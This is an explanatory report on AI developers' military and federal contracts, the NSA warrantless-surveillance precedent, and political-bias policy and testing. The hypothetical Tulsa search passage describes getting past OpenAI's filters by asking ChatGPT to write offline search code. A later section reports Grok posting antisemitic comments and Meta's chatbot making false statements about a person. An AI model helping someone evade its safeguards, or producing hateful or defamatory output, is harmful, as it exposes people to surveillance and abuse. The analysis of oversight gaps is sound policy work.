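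Unlike filters, OpenAI's cleared engineers and researchers could ask what a project is for. OpenAI hasn't said how many there are, which projects they see or whether they can stop one. A security clearance doesn't entitle someone to see every secret programme, and an employee who found a violation couldn't simply tell the public.

OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. To justify that, it would need to know about the violation and be willing to dispute the Pentagon's reading of the clause. It would also have Anthropic's experience to consider.

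OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one, including Anthropic's. thezvi objects that Claude Gov already came with trained refusals, filters and engineers on site. But Anthropic could not read or block prompts on the Pentagon's classified networks. If OpenAI has described its arrangement accurately, it has more technical control than Anthropic had but a much weaker weapons clause.

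That control may not cover every way the military gets OpenAI's models. *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* (Urwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI later signed another contract that lets defence agencies access the models through Amazon Web Services. The safeguards OpenAI described in February might work differently on a service that Amazon runs.

### Google's terms

Google signed its classified deal at 4 p.m. on 27 April, the same day hundreds of its employees asked it to refuse. The time comes from an unnamed source in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Google confirmed that it had amended its Pentagon contract and would provide API access, which lets the Pentagon's software send requests directly to Google's models.

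Everything else known about the terms comes from press reports, mainly by The Information. Early accounts, such as The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*, suggested that Google had accepted "any lawful government purpose" without limits like Anthropic's. A later Next Web article, *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*, quoted a sentence that does mention limits. Under that sentence, the Pentagon "should not" use the system for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", and Google does not intend it for those uses.

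This wording is a weak prohibition. Lawyers normally forbid something with "shall not", as OpenAI's did, and "should not" can easily be read as advice. The condition about human oversight may also apply to both uses. If so, the Pentagon could conduct mass surveillance of Americans with appropriate human oversight. A Google spokeswoman used much the same construction when she said the company was committed to keeping AI out of both uses.

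The word "appropriate" is also a problem, because nobody has reported a definition. thezvi reports that during Anthropic's negotiations, the Pentagon proposed a promise of human oversight that ended with the words "as appropriate", which Anthropic's lawyers considered a way out of the restriction. Unlike OpenAI's published text, Google's sentence explicitly mentions target selection, but an officer's review of the target list would probably satisfy it.

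Google also reportedly has no veto over lawful uses and must adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Some requests would be sensible, such as letting a bomb disposal unit get answers about explosives that a public chatbot should refuse. But no report explains how far a request can go, or whether Google can turn one down. The Next Web reports that Google can't see prompts or answers on networks cut off from the internet. If these reports are right, the Pentagon will largely control Google's filters, whereas OpenAI says it controls its own.

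Google did refuse one piece of military work that year. It had advanced in a $100 million Pentagon contest to build technology for steering swarms of drones by voice, but on 11 February it told the government that it was dropping out. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but records that Bloomberg reviewed showed that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

The Next Web concluded that Google would sell general access to its models but wouldn't build a weapon itself. That distinction makes some sense, since a company is more responsible for a product it designs for one purpose than for a general tool. But it does little to restrain the Pentagon, which could use a general model for some of the same work. Google's withdrawal was effective because Google could stop working without anyone's cooperation. Google isn't known to have been punished for it. It hadn't challenged the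 Pentagon's authority, and its official reason gave officials nothing to dispute.

### xAI and the later suppliers

xAI reached its classified agreement in February, before Anthropic's talks collapsed. The Next Web described it as having no apparent restrictions. That may be accurate, but xAI hasn't published its terms and nobody has reported specific wording, so the contract could contain limits that outsiders haven't seen.

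On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their technology on classified networks for "lawful operational use". The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, which by then included xAI, along with OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* (Curry, 2026) reports that Amazon and Microsoft provide computing infrastructure, while SpaceX, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia provide models. Reflection had not yet publicly released any model.

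Warren complained two months later that the Pentagon still hadn't told Congress or the public what the contracts contained beyond the standard of lawful use. She asked for the full text of all eight. She also asked whether any company had received narrower terms than the Pentagon had offered Anthropic, and whether OpenAI's terms in May were the same as those of 28 February. A new agreement could have changed the paragraphs that OpenAI published.

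Having several suppliers weakens the limits each of them sets. If OpenAI's filters block a task, the Pentagon can try it on Gemini or Grok. OpenAI's contract can prevent the Pentagon from using ChatGPT for domestic surveillance, but not from conducting it with other tools. Warren also cited a New York Times report that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its reservations.

### The clause for civilian agencies

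The General Services Administration (GSA) nearly imposed similar terms on civilian work. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft clause published in March, would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a supplier's AI "for any lawful Government purpose" until the contract ended. It would also have barred the AI from refusing requests because of the supplier's "discretionary policies".

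GSA added that suppliers wouldn't have to retrain their models. Developers could therefore have kept refusals trained into their models, but they would probably have had to remove separate filters that enforced their usage policies. The clause would also have overridden any conflicting developer policy, even if an intermediary held the contract.

GSA dropped both terms in June after strong criticism from industry, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). The new draft limited the licence to the purposes of each contract and to commercially available features. AI companies and other contractors had objected together, which may help explain why they got further with GSA than Anthropic did alone with the Pentagon. Civilian agencies also had less reason to fear that a company would refuse them during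 a war.

GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a deviation from its regulations, which let it skip formal rulemaking for now. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) describes the changes and reports no return of the "any lawful" licence or the ban on refusals. The government may suspend its use of a model at any time. GSA planned to add the clause to its catalogue contracts on 6 November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

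The final clause, like the March draft, overrides conflicting company policies, but its narrower licence should leave fewer conflicts. An agency could still order work that a developer's usage policy forbids, and the developer would do best to object before accepting the order. GSA could change the terms again during formal rulemaking, which will include another round of public comment.

### A search through purchased location data

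Suppose a Pentagon office outside the intelligence agencies has no warrant but buys a year of phone location records covering most people in Tulsa, Oklahoma, along with travel bookings. It wants to use a model to find everyone who visited a particular mosque and then booked a trip to New York. Assume that the purchase and the search are both lawful. Carson used this search as an example, and the Pentagon regularly buys large commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data, according to Warren.

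**OpenAI's original text** would probably allow this. The office would need a foreign intelligence purpose, such as looking for a foreign agent's contacts. It could then argue that its monitoring was not "unconstrained", because it had a stated purpose and followed the Pentagon's rules.

**OpenAI's amended text** seems to forbid it, since the office would be deliberately using purchased data to follow Americans' movements. Carson, imagining himself as an "evil" Pentagon lawyer, found several ways around the clause. He would argue that "surveillance" has a narrow meaning in FISA, which the clause cites, and doesn't cover analyzing legally purchased data. He would also argue that "tracking" and "monitoring" imply watching somebody over time, so a single search is neither.

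The argument about surveillance is weak, because under it the clause's reference to purchased data would cover very little, and courts generally try to give every part of a contract some effect. The argument about single searches is more worrying, since an office could learn a great deal from many of them. A court might never hear either argument, because the people whose data is searched aren't parties to the contract and probably wouldn't know about the search. The government has also relied on secret legal opinions about surveillance before.

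OpenAI's filters might catch the request if the office pasted the records into ChatGPT. But the office could instead ask ChatGPT to write code that searches a database for people who visited one place and later travelled to another, then run the code on its own computers. OpenAI would never see the records or the name of the mosque.

**Google's reported terms** would hardly restrict the search. The office could assign an analyst to check the results and call that appropriate human oversight. If a filter blocked the search, the Pentagon could ask Google to adjust the filter.

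**Anthropic's limits** would forbid the search as Amodei understood them, because Claude would be analysing a whole city's movements. The Pentagon could reply that it was looking for a handful of travellers and that this wasn't "mass" surveillance, a term with no standard definition in American law. Late in the negotiations, thezvi reports, Anthropic offered to allow some work under FISA if Claude didn't have to analyse large amounts of third-party and public data on Americans. The offer suggests the company meant to rule out searches like this one. On a classified network, though, Anthropic would have had to trust the office not to run the search.

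## What happened when telephone companies helped the NSA without warrants?

From October 2001 to January 2007, American telephone companies gave the National Security Agency (NSA) calls, emails and calling records without the court orders the law normally required. They relied on letters saying that the president had authorised the work and that it was lawful. Justice Department lawyers later decided that part of the work had no legal basis. Customers sued, and Congress ended the suits by giving the companies immunity. The episode is probably the closest precedent for an AI developer that lets its government use a model for any lawful purpose and lets the government decide what is lawful.

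### What the law required before 2001

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) generally required the government to get an order from a secret court before it wiretapped anyone inside the United States for foreign intelligence. In an emergency, the attorney general could approve surveillance first and go to the court soon afterwards. The *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), which Congress ordered from the inspectors general of five agencies, describes another exception, which allowed 15 days of surveillance without a warrant after a declaration of war.

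The NSA also knew that the law could cover call records as well as calls. In 1999 it proposed tracing terrorists' contacts through calling records that included disguised American numbers. The Justice Department replied that this was electronic surveillance under FISA and wasn't permissible, according to a classified draft by the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2009) that Edward Snowden later leaked.

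The NSA had reason to complain that getting data under an ordinary FISA order was slow. It waited four to six weeks on average after requesting an order, and by then a suspect might have changed phones. It also needed an order to read a foreigner's webmail if the server was in the United States. Congress could have fixed both problems, and the House intelligence committee asked the NSA for help with an amendment soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The auditors couldn't establish why the effort stopped, but they heard that officials feared a public debate would expose the agency's methods.

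### What the companies supplied

President George W. Bush authorised the programme on 4 October 2001 and renewed it about every 45 days. It covered the content of phone calls and Internet messages, as well as their metadata, such as who contacted whom. The NSA was supposed to collect content only if at least one end of the communication was abroad and there was a suspected link to terrorism.

The NSA needed the companies because they owned the cables and switches. The leaked draft identifies them only by letter:

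| Company | Share of calls into and out of the US | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| A | 39% | Supplied calls, emails, calling records and Internet metadata, all from autumn 2001 |
| B | 28% | Supplied calls and Internet metadata from October 2001, then emails and calling records from early 2002 |
| C | 14% | Supplied calls from October 2001, some calling records in 2002 and 2003, and emails and Internet metadata from April 2005 |
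| D | Internet provider | Supplied a limited amount of email for part of 2003 |
| E | Not given | Its chief executive agreed to help with calling records for the 2002 Winter Olympics, but its general counsel later decided against it |
| F | Internet provider | Its chief executive agreed to supply email, but it stayed out because of worries about liability |
| G | Not given | Its general counsel wanted outside legal advice, and the NSA dropped the request to protect the secret |

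The calling records from A and B covered every call on their long-distance and international networks, so most of the people in them had no connection to terrorism. The NSA looked at very few of these records. In 2006 it estimated that analysts would view about one in every four million, according to the Offices of Inspectors General's *2009 Joint IG Report on the PSP Annex Vol. II* (2009). The programme was therefore less intrusive than the volume of records suggests, but only the agency's internal rules protected customers.

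The first three companies chose to join. Companies A and B had called the NSA after the attacks to ask how they could help, and B offered calling records that the agency had no authority to accept at the time. When NSA staff made their requests in October, they said that participation was voluntary and that they would understand if a company thought the legal risk was too great.

### The letters

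The companies began supplying data once the NSA confirmed that formal letters were coming. The first letters, dated 16 October 2001, stated that the president had authorised the assistance under his constitutional powers, "with the legal concurrence of the Attorney General". The NSA sent 147 letters over five years. Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, told investigators that it was important for the companies to know the attorney general had approved.

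That approval had less legal review behind it than it seemed to. Attorney General John Ashcroft signed the first authorisation on the day he learned of the programme. John Yoo, the only lawyer in the Justice Department's legal advice office whom the White House allowed to know about it, finished his first opinion on the programme on 2 November, more than two weeks after the companies got their letters. Before that he had written only preliminary opinions about hypothetical surveillance.

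In June 2003, Company C asked for a written opinion from Attorney General Ashcroft and an order to comply, citing its possible liability. Ashcroft replied in August that the NSA's request was a lawful use of the president's powers and directed the company to obey. That month, one of his lawyers began warning him about the legal opinions behind the programme.

### March 2004

The warnings came from Patrick Philbin and later Jack Goldsmith, who had joined the programme after Yoo left. Yoo had argued that FISA could not restrict the president's power to conduct searches for national security. He had not mentioned FISA's 15-day wartime exception, even though the exception suggests that Congress had thought about wartime surveillance and set a limit on it. He had also described some of the NSA's activities inaccurately, so his opinions didn't cover what the agency was doing.

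On 4 March 2004 Ashcroft agreed with his deputy, James Comey, that there were legal problems. Ashcroft went into hospital that day with severe pancreatitis, and Comey took over his duties. Comey told the White House that he could not support renewing certain activities unless they were changed. On the evening of 10 March, Gonzales and Bush's chief of staff, Andrew Card, took the renewal to Ashcroft in intensive care. By Comey's account, Ashcroft repeated the objections and pointed to Comey as the man with the authority to sign.

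Bush renewed the programme the next morning, with Gonzales certifying it instead of the attorney general. Comey, Goldsmith and the FBI director, Robert Mueller, drafted resignation letters. On 17 March, Bush agreed to stop the activities that the Justice Department considered unsupported. The NSA shut down its bulk collection of Internet metadata on 26 March.

The companies saw almost none of this. The letters to them of 12 March stated that the counsel to the president had approved the renewal, where earlier letters had named the attorney general. The leaked draft doesn't record anyone explaining the change or any company asking about it. A careful lawyer might have noticed it, since the president's counsel is a much less independent judge of the president's powers than the attorney general. But the lawyer would have had no way to find out that the Justice Department had refused to sign.

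Ashcroft wrote in May 2004 that he had certified the earlier renewals under a misimpression of some of the NSA's activities. So for more than two years the companies had relied on the word of an attorney general who did not fully understand the programme.

The New York Times exposed part of the programme in December 2005. A month later the attorney general sent companies A, B and C certificates stating that the law required no warrant for their help. One company still wanted a court order compelling it to hand over calling records. The Justice Department and the NSA drafted an application, and the secret court approved it in May 2006. The order let the NSA keep collecting essentially the same records, though it limited who could see them and required more reporting. The company's request therefore improved its own legal protection much more than its customers' privacy.

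### Qwest's refusal

Qwest, which operated mainly in the western states, was the best-known company to refuse. In May 2006, USA Today reported, citing anonymous sources, that AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth had given the NSA the calling records of tens of millions of customers. Fox News' *Ex-Qwest CEO Balked at NSA's Request for Records*, which summarised the story, said that Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's chief executive at the time of the request, had been "deeply troubled" by it.

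Nacchio later described an earlier NSA request that he considered illegal and repeatedly turned down. According to court papers reported by CBS News, he went to the agency's headquarters on 27 February 2001 to discuss a $100 million project, and the agency raised another subject, which censors blacked out of the papers. The meeting was more than six months before the attacks, so the request can't have been part of the programme that Bush authorised in October.

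Nacchio claimed that the NSA punished Qwest by denying it work on Groundbreaker, a project to modernise the agency's computer systems. He had a strong reason to say so, because prosecutors had accused him of selling $52 million in shares while he knew that Qwest's finances were shaky. He answered that he had expected large secret contracts. The judge did not let him argue retaliation at his trial, and a jury convicted him of insider trading in April 2007.

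A government filing unsealed that October contradicted Nacchio, as Henson (2007) reported in *Govt. Account Contradicts Nacchio's NSA Allegations*. emptywheel's blog post *Update on the Government's Response to Nacchio* (2007) distinguished the NSA's request from the alleged retaliation. Nobody seemed to dispute that the NSA had asked Qwest for something the company judged illegal, but the available papers didn't show whether Qwest lost the contract for refusing. The retaliation claim remains unproven, so Qwest is weak evidence of what happens to companies that refuse the NSA.

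### Mark Klein and the lawsuits

Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, supplied the most detailed public evidence against a company. In early 2006 he gave the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, documents about an AT&T building on Folsom Street in San Francisco. He said equipment there split the signal in AT&T's fibre-optic cables and sent a copy of the Internet traffic to a secret room the NSA controlled. Klein knew how the equipment was wired, but he could not see what the agency kept or read.

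His documents supported *Hepting v. AT&T*, which EFF (2011) describes as the first lawsuit against a telephone company over the programme. In July 2006 Judge Vaughn Walker refused to dismiss the case, rejecting the idea that a reasonable company in AT&T's position could have believed the alleged mass surveillance was legal. He was ruling on EFF's allegations before any trial, but the decision suggested that the government's assurances might not protect AT&T.

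The Bush administration's Department of Justice (2008) urged senators to pass a bill giving legal immunity to companies "believed to have assisted the Government" after the September 11 attacks. It cited the Senate intelligence committee's concern about losing the private sector's cooperation. Congress granted the immunity in July 2008 in the FISA Amendments Act. Section 802 of the act required courts to dismiss a suit over help to an intelligence agency if the attorney general certified that the case met certain conditions.

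A company qualified if it had received a written request indicating that the president had authorised the activity and that it had been "determined to be lawful". The law did not specify who had to make that determination. This mattered because the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 Amendments Act of 2007* (2007) had noted that one letter named the counsel to the president instead of the attorney general. The attorney general could also certify that a company had not helped, so customers could not tell from a dismissal which companies had taken part.

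Walker dismissed the suits in June 2009. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, unanimously upheld the immunity in December 2011, partly because customers could still sue the government. The court revived one such case, *Jewel v. NSA*, the same day. But *Jewel* ended in 2022 without a ruling on whether the surveillance was legal, because the government successfully argued that the evidence was a state secret.

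There was a reasonable case for the immunity. The companies had acted in an emergency on the attorney general's word and could not check the secret opinions behind it, so it seems harsh to hold them liable for the government's mistake. However, companies that consulted their lawyers were more likely to hesitate or refuse, and in two cases the reason was liability, according to the leaked draft. By removing that risk afterwards, Congress weakened the main reason companies had been cautious. According to the inspectors general, the same Act also let the government intercept international communications more broadly than under the part of the programme Bush had acknowledged.

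### Yahoo goes to court

In August 2007 Congress passed a temporary law, the Protect America Act, that let the government order companies to help it monitor people abroad without a separate warrant for each target. Companies could challenge these orders in the secret FISA court. Yahoo refused to comply and brought a challenge there.

Yahoo lost at every stage. The court found the orders lawful and refused to suspend them during an appeal, so Yahoo began complying under threat of contempt, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo Pursuant to Section 105B*. At one point the government threatened to fine Yahoo $250,000 a day. A higher secret court ruled against the company on 22 August 2008. The public learned about the threatened fines only in September 2014, when the government declassified much of the case and Yahoo prepared to release 1,500 pages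 of documents.

Yahoo's failed challenge also made it harder for other companies to refuse. The ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine* reported that the government got the court's permission to show documents from the case to other technology firms to persuade them to comply.

Still, Yahoo got judges outside the executive branch to decide whether the demand was lawful and to write down their reasons, which the public could eventually read. The telephone companies never asked for either in 2001. Yahoo could do this because the Protect America Act gave it a way to challenge the orders. The NSA's letters of 2001 were requests, which a company could refuse.

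### Are companies a useful check?

Scholars disagree about this partly because they have studied different companies. Jon Michaels, a law professor at UCLA, argued in a 2008 article that intelligence agencies preferred informal arrangements with companies because they could avoid warrants and oversight that way. He wanted the law to require companies to insist on formal procedures and to ensure that Congress and the courts learned of the arrangements. The leaked draft, published five years later, supports his account, since companies A, B and C started work before receiving a letter they had been promised.

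Rozenshtein, the law professor who analysed the Defense Production Act's application to Anthropic, was more hopeful in *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018). He wrote that Apple, Google and Facebook, which hold enormous amounts of personal data, can make surveillance harder by insisting on proper paperwork, going to court, lobbying, or designing products that even they can't unlock, as Apple did with the iPhone.

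*Harvard Law Review*'s *Developments in the Law* (2018) notes that Google received 16,823 requests for user data from law enforcement in one six-month period and produced at least some data in about 80% of cases. This suggests that open fights like Apple's are exceptions. It doesn't show that Google was a weak check on the government, because most requests may have been proper and Google may have narrowed others.

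The companies Michaels describes and those Rozenshtein describes probably acted differently more because of their incentives than their character. Companies A, B and C had long-standing classified relationships with the NSA, and their customers could not see what they were doing. After Snowden's leaks in 2013, technology companies had customers around the world who knew about the surveillance and could take their business elsewhere. On this view, a company is a useful check on the government when it would lose something by cooperating, and secrecy prevents most of that loss.

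### How well does the comparison fit AI?

Similar secrecy applies to AI developers working on classified networks, and they may know even less than the telephone companies did. A company that copied its calling records at least knew which records the NSA had, whereas Anthropic could not read what the Pentagon asked Claude.

AI developers, like the telephone companies, can also depend on the executive's reading of the law. A developer that accepts an "all lawful purposes" term is in much the same position as a company holding one of the NSA's letters, except that it may not get a letter when government lawyers approve a new use. The dispute of March 2004 is a good argument against relying on such approvals. The first lawyers to review Yoo's work closely found serious errors in it, but by then the programme had been running for two years.

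The NSA was gentler than the Pentagon, though. It told companies they could decline, and the leaked draft records no punishment for E, F or G. The telephone companies also had more bargaining power than an AI developer. Three of them carried 81% of the country's international calls. Keith Alexander, who became the NSA's director in 2005, said that losing A and B would do irrevocable damage to American signals intelligence. The Pentagon could replace Claude with competing models within months.

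An AI developer has more control over what it supplies than a telephone company, which has no say in what the NSA does with a record after handing it over. A developer can train a model to translate intercepted foreign messages but to refuse to build profiles of Americans, and the model can keep refusing on a network the developer never sees. This is close to Apple's approach of building a limit into the product, but it is more fragile because the government can test the model, demand a different version or exclude the supplier.

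Withholding a tool also protects people less than withholding data. The NSA did not get the records of a telephone company that refused, unless it found another source. But if a model refuses to search a database of Americans' movements, the government still has the database and can try another model.

Lawsuits are likely to restrain AI developers less than they did the telephone companies. People could sue AT&T because telephone companies owed their customers legal duties of privacy. The people whose data is in a database the government bought usually aren't the developer's customers, and it isn't clear what law a developer would break by supplying the model that analyses it. If courts did find developers liable, Congress could protect them as it protected the telephone companies in 2008, and a developer's lawyers would know that when advising it whether to sign a contract.

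## How have developers answered US demands about political bias in models?

Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI were already adjusting how their models handled politics before July 2025, when President Trump made political neutrality a condition of federal purchases. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have published tests for political bias, and industry groups have persuaded the General Services Administration (GSA) to soften its contract terms. None of the four is known to have openly refused to comply.

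### What the order requires

Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It requires agencies to buy only large language models developed according to two principles.

"Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritizes historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means a model doesn't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

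That exception lets vendors meet the neutrality principle by disclosing a model's specifications, test results or system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation). A company could therefore sell the government a model with an openly stated slant, and the principle would mostly forbid hidden ones. The order is not fully even-handed, though, because DEI is the only dogma it names. Its definition of DEI also includes ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which a model has to discuss if someone asks about them.

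The order binds executive departments, military departments, independent agencies and wholly owned government corporations. It doesn't bind Congress, the courts or any company directly. A vendor takes on the obligation by signing a contract. If the vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of removing the model, but the order doesn't create a fine.

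### The budget office's guidance

Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, issued the detailed rules on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. The rules, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), repeat the two principles but omit the words "such as DEI".

The guidance tells agencies to ask every vendor for four things:

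- the developer's acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises training, risks and test scores;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

Most large developers already publish the first three, so the minimum is easy to meet. An agency can ask for more if it plans a sensitive use, such as a chatbot for the public. It might request the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, or the results of bias tests. It can also ask whether the vendor changed the model to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government, including state and foreign governments.

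Vought told agencies to state in contracts that these requirements are "material" to eligibility and payment. This makes it easier to end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a problem. It could also expose a vendor that knowingly lied about its model to a claim for triple damages under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for scrutinising existing contracts too weakly. The first criticism is fair, because an agency could meet the minimum requirements without testing any of a model's answers. The second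 is a little harsh, since agencies are supposed to amend an old contract before extending it.

### How agencies applied it in 2026

GSA's first draft of a contract clause, published in March, was much stricter than the guidance. It put DEI back in as an example of a dogma and omitted the order's exception for judgments that a user requests or can see. The order clearly allowed a model to write a partisan speech for someone who asked for one, but the draft was less clear on this.

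The draft also let the government test models with its own benchmarks and keep the questions secret. The law firm Baker Botts objected that the clause gave no standard for telling "ideological content" from a legitimate safety measure. Federal officials might treat a company's tests for bias against demographic groups as ideological, even though state laws increasingly require such tests.

GSA revised the draft in June, but the industry still objected. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, argued that language models produce probable answers, so no vendor can promise perfect accuracy. It asked for a standard of commercially reasonable effort, according to 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of American press reports. A coalition of contractors told GSA that companies reselling someone else's model can't guarantee its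 neutrality, Will reported.

The clause that became mandatory in October gave them most of what they wanted. As Will reported, GSA dropped the ban on partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model to put accuracy and objectivity first. GSA also capped what a vendor owes for removing a model at 25% of the affected order.

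Some political risk remains because the government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said the term could mean very different things to different people. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quotes her worry that an agency could use it to label content ideological and then refuse to work with the vendor. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an official could still try to coerce a vendor, but that the shorter clause left less room to do so.

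The Pentagon later told its buyers, in a memo of 20 October, that compliance was mandatory and gave them model wording for tenders and contracts, which they can adapt to the risk of each purchase (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The memo came seven months after the deadline for updating agency procedures, so the Pentagon may not have seen biased chatbots as an urgent problem.

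### Pressure without a contract

Some of the pressure was unrelated to purchasing. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that Trump urged "all American companies" to reject "poisonous Marxism in our technology" when he signed the order. In March 2025, Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, had asked 16 technology companies whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor AI.

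About two weeks before the order, Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to complain that chatbots had ranked Trump last among the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that such answers might break the state's consumer protection law and demanded internal records about how the companies shaped the chatbots' answers.

Bailey's theory was weak when applied to the ranking of presidents, because a ranking is an opinion and a state can't normally punish a company for an opinion it dislikes. The theory would be stronger against a company that advertised neutral answers while knowing it didn't provide them. Developers who promise neutrality to please Washington may therefore give state officials a better case against them.

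### What the developers did

Anthropic's work on political bias began before the order. According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the company had trained Claude since early 2024 to discuss politics without taking sides, and had reported bias assessments for its new models since February 2025. After the order, it automated the assessment, released the code, and updated Claude's system prompt with instructions to be even-handed.

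Anthropic published its test in November 2025, and Fortune (2025) connected the announcement to the administration's campaign against "woke AI". The campaign may well explain why Anthropic publicised the work then, but not why Anthropic began it. A month later, Vought's guidance gave pairs of political prompts, the method Anthropic had used, as an example of a bias test. Anthropic's test could have influenced the guidance, or both could have drawn on a familiar method.

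The test gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposite sides, such as one for an essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and one for an essay defending the Republican alternative. It then compares the depth and quality of the answers. Anthropic used 1,350 pairs across 150 topics and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade them. The even-handedness scores were:

- Gemini 2.5 Pro: 97%
- Grok 4: 96%
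- Claude Opus 4.1: 95%
- Claude Sonnet 4.5: 94%
- GPT-5: 89%
- Llama 4: 66%

The differences among the top four models are too small to mean much. GPT-5's lower score may partly reflect how Anthropic ran the test. It ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without one, and it had found that these prompts can noticeably change the result.

OpenAI rewrote its published guidelines for model behaviour in February 2025 to put more weight on objectivity and intellectual freedom. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), released in October, described its test as the result of a "months-long effort", so work on it may have started before or after the order.

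OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, five per topic, ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. It used a GPT-5 model to check the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Scores ran from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning less bias. The worst-case scores of two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, were 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI said that GPT-5 had reduced bias by about 30%. Strongly worded liberal questions led to more biased answers than strongly worded conservative ones.

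OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. That share is low partly because most people aren't asking about politics. If one response in 1,000 were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that a tenth of the political responses were biased. The company's researchers told Axios that the public probably perceives more bias than they had found (Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025)). The public may be mistaken or may be noticing something the test doesn't measure.

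Meta spoke most bluntly, and did so before the order. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left and blamed the text available on the internet. It reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, compared with 7% for an earlier version. Anthropic, using different prompts, measured a 9% refusal rate for Llama 4, the highest of any model it tested. In August, two weeks after the order, Meta took on the conservative activist Robby Starbuck as an adviser on political bias, but this was part of a settlement of his lawsuit over false statements Meta's chatbot had made about him.

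xAI's best-known changes also came first. Musk had long promoted Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots, and in early July 2025 xAI instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could support them. The company removed that line within days, after Grok posted antisemitic comments. It then told the model not to base its opinions on Musk's, because users had noticed Grok 4 searching for his posts before it answered contested questions. Musk's own complaints about other chatbots explain these changes better than any government demand does.

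### Why tests of bias disagree

In June 2026 The Washington Post tested the leading models on more than two dozen political questions and got very different results. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reported that ChatGPT's model answered nearly all of them with only left-leaning arguments, while Gemini gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers. Even Grok cited left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones on average. According to 商傳媒, Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning views 43% of the time, both sides 47%, and never only right-leaning views.

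| Test | What the model had to do | Size | Result for OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Answer loaded and neutral questions without five faults | About 500 questions | GPT-5 about 30% less biased than older models |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Give equally good help to opposing sides | 1,350 pairs | GPT-5 89% even-handed |
| Schaul, June 2026 | Answer political questions designed by researchers | More than two dozen questions | Left-leaning arguments alone in nearly every answer |

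The models had changed between these tests, but the tests also measured different things. Anthropic's method would give a model full marks for writing equally good essays for and against gun control when asked for each. The same model could still give an answer that the Post would count as left-leaning, if it was asked whether the country should restrict guns and offered only arguments for restriction. Anthropic's result is more useful to a speechwriter, and the Post's to someone who is still making up their mind.

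An older and simpler way to test for political bias is to give a model a multiple-choice political quiz and plot its answers from left to right. These quizzes are cheap and easy to repeat, but OpenAI objects that they cover only a small part of everyday use. Forcing a model to choose an option may also produce an opinion that it would never express unprompted.

Asking people to rate ordinary answers for bias avoids that problem. The Post took its questions from work by Sean Westwood's laboratory at Dartmouth College and researchers at Stanford, in which people compared answers from 24 models. On average, both Republicans and Democrats perceived a leftward slant, though Republicans perceived a stronger one. If perceived bias depends partly on the reader, no model setting will look neutral to everyone.

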